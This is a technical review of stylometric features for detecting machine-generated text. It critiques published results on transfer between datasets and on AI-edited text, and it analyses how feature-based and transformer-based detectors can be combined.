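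Type-token ratio (TTR) depends on text length, but El Attar and colleagues report no test that holds length constant. Such a test is needed because the human texts in their examples are much longer than the machine-written ones. In one pair of news texts, the human article has 978 tokens and a TTR of 0.276, while the continuation by LLaMA-13B has 160 tokens and a TTR of 0.675. In another, the human article has 1,191 tokens and a TTR of 0.292, while the continuation by an OpenAI model has 190 tokens and a TTR of 0.558.

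Heaps' law gives a rough estimate of how much of each TTR gap is due to length. With β = 0.7, a text written like the LLaMA continuation but as long as the first human article would have a TTR of about 0.39. For the second pair, the figure is 0.32. Length would then account for roughly 70% of the first gap and 90% of the second. These percentages depend on the assumed value of β, and they do not describe the whole dataset because the researchers chose the pairs to illustrate a contrast.

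The results by domain are consistent with the same suspicion. Among the domains held out of training, removing lexical richness hurt most on XSum, the news collection from which these examples come (27.8 points), and least on the encyclopedia-based SQuAD (2.0 points). Raw length cannot be the only signal, because the SVM did slightly better on unfamiliar text without the feature group that contains the token and character counts. But the SVM could still be using length through TTR, which also carries information about it.

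Better evidence comes from Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*. They compared about 5,000 human texts with 40,000 texts by eight open-weight generators, in five domains, using 14 features and logistic regression. Their classifier reached 91.7% accuracy on balanced in-domain tests. The two features that mattered most consistently were TTR, which they call lexical diversity, and the entropy of the word frequencies:

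H = −Σ p(w) log₂ p(w)

Here p(w) is the share of the text's tokens that are the word w. Entropy is high when a text spreads its tokens over many words. The average machine text was two standard deviations above the human average in TTR and one above in entropy.

Length alone is unlikely to explain why the machine texts had both higher entropy and higher TTR. Longer texts tend to have higher entropy but lower TTR, so a difference in length would push the two features in opposite directions. If every word in a text were different, H would equal log₂ N, and doubling the length would add one bit of entropy. Real texts repeat words, so their entropy still rises with length, but by less.

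Shan and colleagues also tested the effect of text length. Removing the word and sentence counts lowered accuracy only from 91.7% to 91.0%, but this is a weak test because TTR and entropy both depend on length. In a stronger test, they divided the texts into four bands by length and trained a separate classifier for each. Accuracy ranged from 90.2% to 95.3%, and TTR was the most important feature in every band, so length does not explain why lexical richness is useful for detection in this dataset.

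The footprint varies between datasets, however. Pudasaini and colleagues publish average feature values for three other datasets. Machine texts had a higher average TTR than human texts in PAN (0.590 against 0.555), a lower one in COLING (0.608 against 0.626) and the same one in Ghostbuster (0.494). The machine texts were shorter on average in all three, which should have raised their TTR.

Accuracy also depends on which model generated the text. It was 79.5% for GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest open-weight model that Shan and colleagues could not easily detect, and scrambling the TTR values made no measurable difference. Accuracy was also lower for two proprietary models, at 82.1% for Gemini-3-Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4-mini. However, these smaller experiments are hard to compare with the main one. Llama-3.1-8B scored 97.8% in the main experiment but 80.7% in a smaller test at the same sampling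 temperature, and the smaller sample is unlikely to explain a 17-point gap for a classifier with 14 inputs.

The word "consistent" in the paper's title refers to which features matter when a classifier trains and tests on similar texts. Shan and colleagues left out one generator or domain at a time to check whether the ranking of the features changed, but they did not measure accuracy on the one they left out.

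### From one dataset to another

Pudasaini and colleagues trained four kinds of classifier on 30 features and tested how well they transferred between PAN (essays, news and fiction) and COLING (a larger set that includes Reddit posts, student essays and scientific papers). The best classifier trained on PAN, an SVM, had an F1 of 97.3% on PAN, but the four PAN-trained classifiers scored between 67.2% and 76.6% on COLING. The COLING-trained classifiers scored between 78.1% and 82.8% on PAN, about as well as on COLING itself. The researchers suggest that COLING's variety may have made these classifiers more robust.

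Transfer between COLING and PAN largely failed in both directions, but this is hard to see from F1 for the machine class, because a program that labelled every text "machine" would also score well. In a sample of 10,000 COLING test texts that the researchers analysed, 6,280 were machine-written. On that sample, the program would have a precision of 62.8%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 77.1%, which is higher than the score of any PAN-trained classifier. On PAN's 2,312 machine texts and 1,277 human ones, its F1 would be 78.4%, and three of the four COLING-trained classifiers were within two points of that.

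The in-domain result on COLING has the same problem. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had the best F1, at 80.3%. In the analysed sample, it flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human texts as machine-written, a false-positive rate of 74%.

The researchers used SHAP, which divides a classifier's score among its input features, to find out what the classifiers relied on. On PAN, the most influential feature was the diversity of parts of speech. On COLING, it was the number of paragraphs, followed by how much a file-compression program could shrink the text. Among the COLING texts that the random forest classified correctly, the human texts had a median of 17 paragraphs and the machine texts a median of one. The classifier often flagged single-paragraph human texts as machine-written. Paragraph breaks may reflect how someone collected or stored a text. For example, copying an essay into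 a web form can remove them.

The published averages point to another possible cause of the failure. Pudasaini and colleagues define part-of-speech diversity as the entropy of the part-of-speech labels, and its average is about 2.3 on PAN but 12 on COLING. With *k* labels, entropy cannot exceed log₂ *k*, so a value of 12 would require more than 4,000 labels, and English taggers use a few dozen. The feature seems to have been computed differently for the two datasets. Because this feature was also the most influential one on PAN, the mismatch alone could have caused much of the failure to transfer.

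On a third dataset, Ghostbuster, the features did much better. The PAN-trained SVM had an average F1 of only 64.0%, but averaging its probabilities with those of the other three classifiers raised this to 94.6%. All four used the same features, so the features must have carried useful information that the SVM did not use well by itself. The paper does not list the other three classifiers' separate scores on Ghostbuster, so one of them may have done nearly as well without averaging.

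Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026), in *Detecting the Machine*, provide a cleaner comparison with neural detectors. They paired each human answer with a machine answer within 20% of its word count, which removes most of the signal from length. The machine answers were written by ChatGPT in one dataset, HC3, and by Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, in the other, ELI5. The table gives AUROC for each combination of training and test data.

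| Detector | HC3 to HC3 | HC3 to ELI5 | ELI5 to ELI5 | ELI5 to HC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, 22 features | 0.977 | 0.783 | 0.962 | 0.634 |
| XGBoost, more than 60 features | 1.000 | 0.863 | 0.997 | 0.904 |
| RoBERTa | 0.999 | 0.974 | 1.000 | 0.966 |
| DeBERTa | 0.991 | 0.876 | 0.953 | 0.889 |

When trained and tested on the same dataset, the larger feature set matches RoBERTa. When tested on a different dataset, RoBERTa is far ahead, and the 22 features lose between 18 and 34 points of AUROC. More than two thirds of HC3's question-and-answer pairs come from the same Reddit forum as ELI5, so much of the loss must come from the change of generator or from differences in how the two datasets were made.

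The larger feature set transfers better, but it includes perplexity scores from GPT-2, which are not stylometric features. GPT-2's perplexity alone, with no detection training, had an AUROC of 0.910 on HC3 and 0.907 on ELI5. Both are higher than XGBoost's results across datasets. Baidya and colleagues did not test the larger set without perplexity, so their results cannot show whether the additional measures of style helped.

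The extra features made a simpler classifier transfer worse. Logistic regression trained on HC3 improved from 0.888 to 0.972 in-domain when the set grew from 22 features to more than 60, but its AUROC on ELI5 fell from 0.741 to 0.673. In El Attar and colleagues' ablation, added features also raise the in-domain score and lower the score on unfamiliar text.

These results also show that feature-based detectors do not generally have better-placed decision thresholds than neural ones. When trained on one dataset and tested on the other, XGBoost was about 73% accurate in both directions, whereas RoBERTa reached 79.7% and 90.5%. DeBERTa did worst when it moved from HC3 to ELI5, with an accuracy of 57.3% despite an AUROC of 0.876. It gave the human texts in ELI5 an average machine probability of 0.85 and so flagged most of them, while XGBoost gave the machine texts an average of only 0.50 and missed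 many. The features' lead in macro F1 in El Attar and colleagues' experiment may therefore be specific to their data and choice of network.

### A hidden test set

Researchers who test their own detectors can tune them to the test data, even unintentionally. A competition with hidden test data avoids this. PAN, a long-running series of text analysis competitions, held one on detection in 2025. According to *Overview of PAN 2026* (2026), the 2025 edition focused on whether detectors still worked on text altered in unknown ways to hide signs of machine writing.

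StylOch, the entry by Ochab and colleagues, applied boosted decision trees to their 4,594 frequencies of word and grammar sequences. They trained it on 563,571 texts from several public datasets because their earlier detector, trained on tweets, how-to articles and legal documents, had transferred poorly to reviews and news. Its F1 on those texts was 0.54, compared with 0.81 for the best system in the competition it had entered.

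The larger training set did not solve the problem. PAN ranked entries by the mean of five measures, including AUROC and F1. StylOch's mean fell from 0.976 on the public validation data to 0.897 in the final evaluation. A baseline from the organisers, a linear SVM on weighted word frequencies, reached 0.922. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025) lists the winner, a fine-tuned language model called mdok, at 0.989.

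StylOch's AUROC was 0.904, compared with 0.963 for the baseline and 0.995 for mdok. Because AUROC is measured across all thresholds, a misplaced threshold does not explain StylOch's deficit. Its false-positive rate was 12.4%, about twenty times mdok's 0.6%. StylOch had particular difficulty with disguised texts, and its AUROC fell from 0.958 on the undisguised texts to 0.884 on a test set made up largely of disguised ones.

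Pudasaini and colleagues write that their F1 of 97.3% would place second on the PAN leaderboard. Their published error rates correspond exactly to the 1,277 human and 2,312 machine texts in the public validation data, so they apparently compared a validation score with other teams' scores on the hidden test. StylOch's score fell between validation and final evaluation, and theirs might too.

### Text that a model has edited

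All the results so far concern text that a generator wrote from a prompt or an opening passage, but people also ask language models to correct or rephrase their own writing. Shan and colleagues had three language models edit 1,000 human texts using 31 prompts, such as requests to fix the grammar or make the tone more formal, which produced more than 270,000 edited versions.

AI editing slightly raised the type-token ratio (TTR) and slightly lowered entropy, whereas fully generated text is higher than human text on both. A classifier trained to separate human text from generated text therefore missed most edited text. It flagged 32% of the texts in which the editor had changed 60% to 80% of the words, while one version of EditLens, a neural detector built to recognise AI editing, flagged 94% of them.

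Training on edited texts helped, but the features still separated human from edited text less well than EditLens, with an AUROC of 0.80 compared with 0.97. At a false-positive rate of 5%, they detected 34% of edited texts, while EditLens detected 91%.

The features distinguished edited text from generated text better than EditLens did, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.85. The comparison favours the features, because the researchers trained the feature-based classifier for this task and used EditLens as it was. The edited texts in the training and evaluation samples also appear to come from the same 20 human originals, which would make the task easier for the feature-based classifier.

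The paper names lexical density as the strongest sign of editing and reports a large decrease in it. But in the paper's breakdown by type of edit, lexical density rises for seven of the eight types and is practically unchanged for the other, grammar correction. The overall effect cannot be a large decrease if both analyses measure the same thing.

The 14 features don't count some words that are signs of editing. The word "notably" was 27 times as frequent in the edited texts as in the human ones, and "consequently" was 21 times as frequent. EditLens can use such words because it takes the text itself as input.

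## Why features taken from the same text could help, and why they might not

In a combined detector, the features sit beside a network that already receives the text, and every feature is a function of that text. Information theory gives this objection an exact form. Let X be a text, Y its label (human or machine) and f(X) a feature. The mutual information I(X; Y) measures how much X reduces uncertainty about Y. By the data processing inequality, no calculation on X can increase it:

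I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Supplying the feature f(X) alongside the text X adds no information about Y either, because X determines f(X). A detector that extracted all the information about Y in X would therefore gain nothing from any such feature.

Stylometric features computed from a text add no information beyond what the text contains, but they might still help a detector by putting that information into a form it can use. Transformer layers are useful for the same reason, even though each layer is a function of the one before it and so adds no information either.

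### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the point with intercepted messages. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the opponent's plans, but it is useless to anyone who cannot decrypt it. The paper therefore defines information relative to a set of available predictors, 𝒱:

I_𝒱(X → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | X)

Here H_𝒱(Y | X) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor in 𝒱 achieves with X as its input, and H_𝒱(Y) is the lowest that any predictor in 𝒱 achieves without X. If 𝒱 contains every possible function, the difference H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | X) is ordinary mutual information. If 𝒱 is smaller, the data processing inequality can fail, and computation can "create usable information".

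Suppose 𝒱 contains only linear classifiers on word counts, and human and machine texts differ only in their type-token ratio (TTR). The counts determine the TTR exactly, but no weighted sum of them equals it, because the number of distinct words depends on which counts are above zero. Adding the TTR as an input could greatly improve such a classifier.

A transformer can represent far more functions than a linear classifier, so hand-crafted features are less necessary for it. But training does not necessarily find the best function it can represent. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes this point about estimates of usable information, which in practice come from training a network and measuring its cross-entropy on held-out texts. The information objection therefore leaves open the empirical question of what a particular encoder, trained on particular texts, fails to extract. Supporters of features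 point to four places where it might fail.

### Four replies to the objection

One reason hand-crafted features could help is that training data are finite. A hand-written rule brings in knowledge from outside the training set, because people chose to measure sentence length or vocabulary before seeing those texts. This advantage is small on familiar text. Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026), in *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, fine-tuned each of their detectors on only 1,500 human texts and 1,500 machine texts. Accuracy was nearly perfect on further texts of the same kind but fell as low as 57% on other kinds. Three thousand examples were enough to find patterns that separate the classes, but not enough to determine which of those patterns would hold on other kinds of text. If prior knowledge about style is valuable, it should help on those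 other kinds, although the encoder also has prior knowledge from its training on ordinary text.

The second reply is that the network may not receive the whole text. Many encoders accept at most 512 tokens, roughly 400 English words, and discard the rest. A feature computed from the whole document can then contain information missing from the network's input, so the objection no longer applies. This is important for news but irrelevant to short reviews. An encoder with this limit would miss nearly half of the 978-token news article among El Attar and colleagues' examples, but none of its much shorter machine-written counterpart.

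In such a case, the feature may mostly capture the document's length rather than its style. An encoder with a longer input, such as Longformer, would also recover the missing text. To test whether the style measures themselves help, a researcher would have to compute them from the same 512 tokens that the encoder reads.

According to the third reply, ratios over a whole document are awkward for a network to compute. That is true of some features and not of others. The share of nouns is an average over tokens, and attention, the operation by which a transformer combines tokens' vectors, is itself a weighted average. TTR is harder, but it can also take the form of an average:

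TTR = (1/N) × Σ 1/cᵢ

where cᵢ is the number of times that the word at position i occurs in the text. In "I saw a man with a saw", three words contribute 1 each and the four tokens of "saw" and "a" contribute ½ each, which gives 5/7 as before. A transformer could approximate this in two steps, with one layer comparing each token with its copies and a later one averaging the results. Words that the tokenizer splits into pieces complicate the comparison. The architecture does not rule out TTR, then, but training has to arrive at this arrangement from nothing more than human and machine labels, and a simpler pattern that separates the training texts will do just as well.

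The last reply is that a small set of features leaves less room to memorise topics. The standard version of BERT represents a text with 768 numbers, and fine-tuning can reshape all of them to fit the subjects of the training texts. Thirty ratios cannot record that a text is about cricket. This is a good argument for a classifier that uses only the features, but a much weaker one for a combined detector, because the encoder keeps all 768 of its numbers and can still memorise topics.

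However, removing information can help. In *Robust AI-Generated Text Detection by Restricted Embeddings*, Kuznetsov, Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024) trained logistic regression on RoBERTa's representations and tested it on unfamiliar domains. They then erased linguistic properties from the representations, using a projection that prevents any linear classifier from recovering them. Erasing the top-level structure of sentences raised average balanced accuracy from 73.0% to 75.1%, and erasing the depth of the syntax tree raised it to 73.9%. Erasing tense made no significant difference.

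A larger improvement came from deleting individual numbers from BERT's representation. On a second dataset, this raised average balanced accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of domain and generator from 71.1% to 85.2%. It also made the text's form harder to recover from the representation. Classifier accuracy fell from 73.8% to 44.1% for sentence length and from 60.7% to 36.7% for top-level sentence structure. The researchers chose which numbers to delete using two domains of the same dataset, so the measured gain is probably too high. On the first dataset, the same method raised RoBERTa's score by only 1.5 points. Deletion did not help Phi-2, a larger model, but Phi-2 already scored 86.7%.

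This result complicates the case for stylometric features. Sentence length and syntactic depth are standard in stylometric feature sets, yet detectors transferred better after losing much of that information. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that erasing information about properties such as swapped or out-of-place words made detectors worse on unfamiliar generators, but few stylometric feature sets measure such properties.

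### What the encoder already represents

Researchers use probes to find out what a representation contains. A probe is a simple model that predicts some property of a text from the network's vector for it. Probes bear directly on combined detectors, because a detector's last layer is usually linear too. In the simplest combined detector,

p = σ(w · h + v · s + b)

where h is the representation, s the list of feature values, and w and v their weights. If a linear probe could predict every feature exactly from h, the term v · s would be just another weighted sum of the numbers in h. The plain detector could then match the combined one by changing w.

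In *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020) used linear probes to predict 68 features from BERT's CLS vector, using about 24,000 English sentences. They scored the probes by the rank correlation between predicted and true values. Since many features depend on sentence length, they also recorded how well length alone predicts each one.

| Feature group | Correlation, probe on BERT | Correlation, sentence length alone |
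|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary (type-token ratios) | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Parts of speech and lexical density | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Shape of the syntax tree | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Subordinate clauses | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| All 68 features | 0.69 | 0.38 |

BERT had not been trained on any of these features, yet it clearly represents a good deal of style, although much of the high score for syntax trees comes from sentence length. But 0.69 is well short of 1, so a linear layer cannot recover the features exactly. The experiment also covers only single sentences, in which few words repeat, so it provides little evidence about how well BERT represents the TTR of a 600-word essay.

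Fine-tuning can remove some of this information. Miaschi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to distinguish essays by native speakers of Italian from essays by native speakers of another language, and repeated this for ten languages. The correlation for TTR in the last layer fell by 0.06 to 0.20, with the largest drop for Spanish, the hardest language to distinguish from Italian. The paper does not mark these drops as statistically significant. If detection training has a similar effect, stylometric features could restore what it removes. But they might not improve the in-domain score, since the network reached that score without the lost information.

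*Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for detection itself. Its stylometric classifier used more than 930 features, including function words, punctuation and grammatical links. Its neural detector was a fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. A third classifier used Gemma without fine-tuning. A sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal vectors into many separate signals, produced a list of the patterns Gemma responded to in each text, and logistic regression learned to classify texts from these lists. All three classifiers were trained on the COLING data. The table gives their AUROC.

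| Classifier | In-domain | COLING, development test | COLING, final test | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stylometric features | 0.819 | 0.801 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Fine-tuned Gemma | 0.998 | 0.925 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Internal signals of Gemma without fine-tuning | 0.971 | 0.962 | 0.942 | 0.952 |

On all three unfamiliar test sets, the fine-tuned detector does worse than a linear classifier built on the same model before fine-tuning. The detector therefore misses usable signals, as supporters of stylometric features suspect. But those signals were already in the network, and they are much stronger than the 930 stylometric features. Not all of them are stylistic, since the most influential ones on COLING included web-page code and the standard wording of software licences.

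### Training with little left to learn

Even a feature that the network lacks may receive almost no weight. Let y be 1 for a machine text and 0 for a human one. Training adjusts the weight of feature j in proportion to the slope of the cross-entropy penalty, which is

(p − y) × sⱼ

For a machine-written text with a feature value of 1, the slope of the loss with respect to that feature's weight is −0.3 if the detector gives the text a 0.7 probability of being machine-written, but only −0.001 if it gives 0.999. So once the encoder fits nearly all the training texts, the feature weights barely change, even if the features would help on unfamiliar text.

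The argument is weaker at the start of training, when every predicted probability is near 0.5 and the slopes are large. A feature with an obvious link to the label can gain weight before the encoder has adapted. How much it gains depends on the relative learning rates and on how the designer combines the feature with the encoder. Training the encoder first and then adding the features, using the same texts, would leave the features the least to contribute.

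### When a second score helps

A feature-based classifier that is less accurate than the network may still be worth adding if it captures signals the network misses. *SV-Detect* (2026) reports that a classifier using typography, formatting and stock phrases reached an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.82 on one benchmark and between 0.88 and 0.91 on another. Its full detector, which uses a language model's internal vectors, did better, and the paper attributes the difference to signals that the surface features do not capture. This comparison does not show whether the surface features capture anything that the network misses.

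Extending the earlier bell-curve model to two scores separates these questions. Let S₁ be the neural score and S₂ the feature-based one, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1 within each class. They separate the classes by d₁ and d₂, and their correlation within each class is r. A combined score S₁ + k·S₂ then has a separation, measured in standard deviations, of

D = (d₁ + k·d₂) / √(1 + k² + 2·r·k)

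The value of k that maximises D is (d₂ − r·d₁) / (d₁ − r·d₂), provided that the lower part of the fraction is positive. With this value,

D² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2·r·d₁·d₂) / (1 − r²) = d₁² + (d₂ − r·d₁)² / (1 − r²)

and the AUROC is Φ(D/√2), as for a single score. The second form shows where any gain comes from. Part of the second score is predictable from the first, and if the feature-based score merely echoed the neural one with some noise, its separation would be r·d₁. Only a departure from that value adds anything.

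For a neural score with d₁ = 2.5, the AUROC is 0.961 on its own. The table shows what a second score adds.

| d₂ | AUROC of second score alone | Correlation r | Best weight k | Combined AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.856 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.980 |
| 1.5 | 0.856 | 0.3 | 0.37 | 0.968 |
| 1.5 | 0.856 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.961 |
| 1.5 | 0.856 | 0.8 | −0.38 | 0.969 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.6 | −0.60 | 0.986 |

At r = 0.6, which equals d₂/d₁, a second score with an AUROC of 0.856 adds nothing to the first. In the last row, a score that cannot separate the classes on its own gives the largest gain. A measure of formality could do this if human and machine texts were equally formal on average but the neural detector gave higher scores to formal texts of both kinds. Subtracting some of the formality score would then correct the error.

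Bansal and Pepe (2011), in *When Does Combining Markers Improve Classification Performance*, derived these results for medical tests. They found that when two tests are positively correlated, the benefit of adding the second falls to zero and then rises as the second test's accuracy increases, with the zero at d₂ = r·d₁. They also found that gains from uncorrelated tests can be small. A blood test with an AUROC of 0.7 detected 18.3% of cancers at a false-positive rate of 5%, and adding an independent test with an AUROC of 0.6 would raise this only to 20.6%.

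The correlation has to be computed separately for human and machine texts. Any two useful scores tend to be higher for machine texts, so they correlate across the whole dataset even if they are unrelated within each class. In the table's first row, r is 0 within each class, but the correlation across equal numbers of human and machine texts would be 0.47. A researcher who relied on that figure would wrongly conclude that the features largely repeat the network's score.

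The formula also assumes that k suits the texts being classified, but a detector learns k from its training data. Suppose it learned k = 0.6, as in the first row, and the neural score's separation drops to 1.5 on unfamiliar text, an AUROC of 0.856. If the feature-based score keeps its separation of 1.5 and the two scores remain uncorrelated, the combination reaches 0.927. If the feature-based score becomes uninformative, the combination falls to 0.818, below the neural score alone. In this example, the features help only if their own AUROC on the unfamiliar text is above about 0.62.

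### Features shift too

Hand-crafted features often hold up badly on kinds of text the detector wasn't trained on. When El Attar and colleagues tested domains held out of training, removing length and other surface features improved results on two story and news collections but worsened them on news summaries and question answering. A difference between human and machine text can even reverse from one dataset to another. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of detection in Russian, cites two earlier papers that reached opposite findings on whether human or machine text has the more varied vocabulary, and attributes this to the choice of human writers for comparison. If a difference is reversed in the new texts, a detector that relies on it would do better without that feature.

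Xia and colleagues examined whether such shifts explain the failures of neural detectors. They collected human-written abstracts, news articles, product reviews and answers to questions, and had seven open-weight generators write counterparts using six prompting strategies. The prompts specified the length of the human original, and the researchers removed headings, lists and stock openings such as "Certainly!". They fine-tuned RoBERTa and DeBERTa separately on each of the 168 combinations of generator, prompt and dataset.

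Changing the prompt usually did little harm, but accuracy fell to between 80% and 89% when prompts included three human-written examples. Detectors trained on text by Qwen or Solar models did poorly on text by Llama. Changing the dataset reduced accuracy the most, and the 57% mentioned earlier came from detectors trained on abstracts and tested on news articles.

To explain these results, the researchers computed 80 linguistic features. For each feature they took the average difference between human and machine texts in the training data and subtracted the same difference in the test data. They correlated this shift with accuracy over all pairs of training and test sets. Across generators, accuracy correlated most strongly with the shift in past-tense use for DeBERTa (0.416) and with the shift in the pronoun "it" for RoBERTa (0.385). Squaring these correlations shows that the two shifts account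 for about 17% and 15% of the variation in accuracy, respectively.

To allow for chance findings among 80 features, the researchers applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% significance level by the number of features, giving a threshold of 0.0625% for each. After this correction, 15 features remained significant across generators for DeBERTa and 28 for RoBERTa. Only two remained significant across prompts for DeBERTa and three for RoBERTa. No features remained significant for either model across datasets, where accuracy fell furthest.

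The absence of significant features across datasets is not strong evidence that style is irrelevant there. There are only 112 pairs of training and test sets across datasets, compared with 196 across generators, so a correlation must reach about 0.32 to be significant across datasets but only 0.24 across generators. The highest value across datasets was 0.296, for the passive voice. The shifts are also signed, so if moving from abstracts to news did as much harm as moving from news to abstracts, the two shifts would have opposite signs and the correlation would be zero, however large the effect. On the other hand, the pairs are not independent, because each detector appears in several of them, and this makes the significant results look more certain than they are.

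The results across generators suggest that the detectors learned stylistic cues that held for one generator but not for another. If the detectors ignored tense and pronouns, shifts in these features would have no direct effect on their accuracy, so the results do not support the claim that networks miss style. Adding a past-tense feature would not make a detector work better on another generator, because the feature's values would shift in the same way and the classifier would have learned its weight from the same training texts.

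A correlation cannot prove that the detectors used these cues, because generators that differ in tense also differ in other ways. Dugan and colleagues have more direct evidence from their detector of machine-written peer reviews. Its strongest signs of human authorship included sentences beginning with "I" and the use of "seem" to express an opinion, which appeared in about 60,000 human reviews and 1,100 machine ones. When they had a language model rewrite reviews to remove one such pattern at a time, the detector's score moved in the expected direction for 89% to 99% of the patterns. On the more varied COLING texts, the figure was 60% to 81%.

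Encoders also differ in the cues they pick up. The correlation with "it" was 0.385 for RoBERTa but 0.236 for DeBERTa, although both were trained on the same texts. A feature that duplicates a signal in one encoder may therefore add information to another, and a gain with RoBERTa may not carry over to DeBERTa.

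## Joining the features to a transformer

The simplest combined detector is p = σ(w · h + v · s + b), where *h* is the encoder's representation of the text and *s* contains the stylometric features. It gives each feature the same weight in every text, even though a type-token ratio of 0.6 is low for a tweet and high for a long essay. Published designs address this either by passing *h* and *s* through further layers together or by training a separate classifier on the features and combining its score with the encoder's.

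### Concatenation

Concatenation means writing the feature values after the numbers in the representation to form one longer vector. Kumarage and colleagues used it in 2023 to detect machine-written tweets, because a tweet has too few words for an encoder to classify reliably. They appended their normalised features to RoBERTa's CLS vector and passed the result through four fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input:

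r = R([h; s])

p = softmax(C(r))

Here [h; s] is h followed by s, R is the two layers that shrink this vector, and C is the two layers that classify it. The softmax function turns the final outputs for "human" and "machine" into probabilities that add up to 1.

The extra layers let a detector use a feature in some texts and not in others. Suppose one unit computes max(0, h₁ + s₁ − 1), where h₁ is 1 for legal prose, s₁ is 1 for long sentences, and each is 0 otherwise. Its output is positive only for legal prose with long sentences. A single linear layer cannot compute this function.

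Concatenating the features with the encoder's output is easy to implement and adds few weights. But 30 features joined to the 768 numbers from a standard encoder make up less than 4% of the combined vector, so they start with little influence.

### Feature attention

*Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* adds a small network that weights 30 features separately for each text and expands them to 128 numbers:

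a = softmax(W₂ · ReLU(LN(W₁ · s)))

z = P(a ⊙ s)

p = softmax(M([h; z]))

W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights. LN, or layer normalisation, rescales a vector to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The symbol ⊙ multiplies each feature by its own attention weight. P expands the weighted features, and M is the final classifier. P has one layer in the paper's equations but two in its list of layer sizes, and the example below follows the list.

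This example uses a 600-word essay and the BERT version of the detector. The individual values are invented, but the sizes and the threshold are from the paper.

1. The tokenizer splits the essay into about 770 tokens and keeps the first 512. BERT's 12 layers process them and produce a CLS vector of 768 numbers.
2. A separate program computes the features and keeps the 30 that the researchers selected on the training data. It then applies median scaling. With a median Flesch score of 60 and an interquartile range of 20, a score of 45 becomes −0.75.
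3. The attention network expands the 30 values to 128 and reduces them to 30 again. The softmax turns these into 30 weights that add up to 1, so the average weight is 0.033. If the Flesch score receives a weight of 0.10, its value becomes −0.075.
4. Two more layers expand the 30 weighted values to 128 numbers.
5. The program appends these to the CLS vector, which gives 896 numbers. The features now account for 14% of the vector.
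6. The classifier reduces the 896 numbers to 384 and then to two outputs. If these are −0.2 for "human" and 1.4 for "machine", the machine probability is σ(1.6), or 0.83.
7. The threshold is 0.70, which the researchers chose on validation data, so the detector labels the essay machine-written.

If a person wrote the essay, the training penalty is −log(1 − 0.83), or about 1.8. The optimiser, AdamW, then adjusts both branches, with a learning rate of 0.00002 for the encoder and 0.001 for the feature layers. It divides each slope by a running estimate of its usual size, so a weight rarely moves by much more than the learning rate in one step. The feature layers can therefore change 50 times as fast as the encoder. They start from random values and need large steps, but steps of that size in the encoder could destroy what BERT learned about language before fine-tuning.

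The argument for attention is that a feature's usefulness depends on the text. For example, if other features indicate that a text is very short, the network can reduce the weight of the type-token ratio. But it computes the weights from the 30 features alone, so it cannot use genre information from the encoder. The attention weights are also a poor guide to a feature's importance, because doubling a feature's attention weight in every text has the same effect as doubling its weights in the next layer.

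*Feature-Augmented Transformers* does not compare attention with plain concatenation of the same features. Zhang and Xie (2025), in *Multi-Hierarchical Feature Detection for Large Language Model Generated Text*, tested a related mechanism that weights whole branches: DeBERTa's representation, grammatical features and statistics from GPT-2. Accuracy was 88.9% without the adaptive weighting and 89.7% with it. The paper gives both figures a margin of more than one point either way, which is larger than the difference between them, so the weighting may have added nothing.

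In their later detector, Mady and colleagues replaced the 30 attention weights with a single gate. They first expanded the features to a vector z of 1,024 numbers, the size of their encoder's representation, and then computed

g = σ(v · tanh(W · [h; z]))

and passed [h; g·z] to the classifier. The tanh function squeezes each number into the range from −1 to 1. The gate g lies between 0 and 1 and turns the whole feature vector up or down. Unlike the attention network, the gate depends on the encoder's representation, so it could in principle shut out the features in genres where they mislead. It cannot shut out one feature and keep another.

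### Separate classifiers

In the third design, the encoder and the features each produce their own probability, and only those probabilities meet. Kristanto, Hakim and Yusuf (2025), in *Simplex-Optimized Hybrid Ensemble for Large Language Model Text Detection*, combined three classifiers in this way. The first is a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The second makes 20 slightly altered versions of a text and measures how much more probable GPT-2 finds the original, since machine text tends to lose probability when altered. The third is a random forest on five features: type-token ratio, variance of sentence length, average depth of the syntax tree, how far the use of common words departs from a human reference, and perplexity. The combined score is a weighted average:

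p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃, with every weight at least 0 and w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1

The researchers tried all 231 combinations of three weights that sum to 1, in steps of 0.05, and kept the one with the highest F1 on validation data. The chosen weights were usually close to 0.55 for RoBERTa, 0.30 for the altered-text score and 0.15 for the features. With these weights, if the three probabilities for a text are 0.60, 0.45 and 0.20, the weighted average is 0.495. At a threshold of 0.5, RoBERTa alone would flag this text, but the ensemble would not.

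With these weights, a RoBERTa probability above 0.91 is enough to take the average above 0.5, and when it is below 0.09 the other two classifiers cannot raise the average to 0.5. The features can therefore change a decision only when RoBERTa's probability is between these values, and the paper reports that its RoBERTa was overconfident.

The test set contains 5,000 human texts and 5,000 machine texts. The machine texts come from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which produced none of the training texts, and from a program that paraphrased machine output. The last column gives the false-positive rate on 1,000 scientific texts written by humans, if the paper reports it.

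| Detector | Accuracy | AUROC | False positives, scientific texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features alone | 78.5% | 0.850 | |
| RoBERTa alone | 89.2% | 0.945 | 8.9% |
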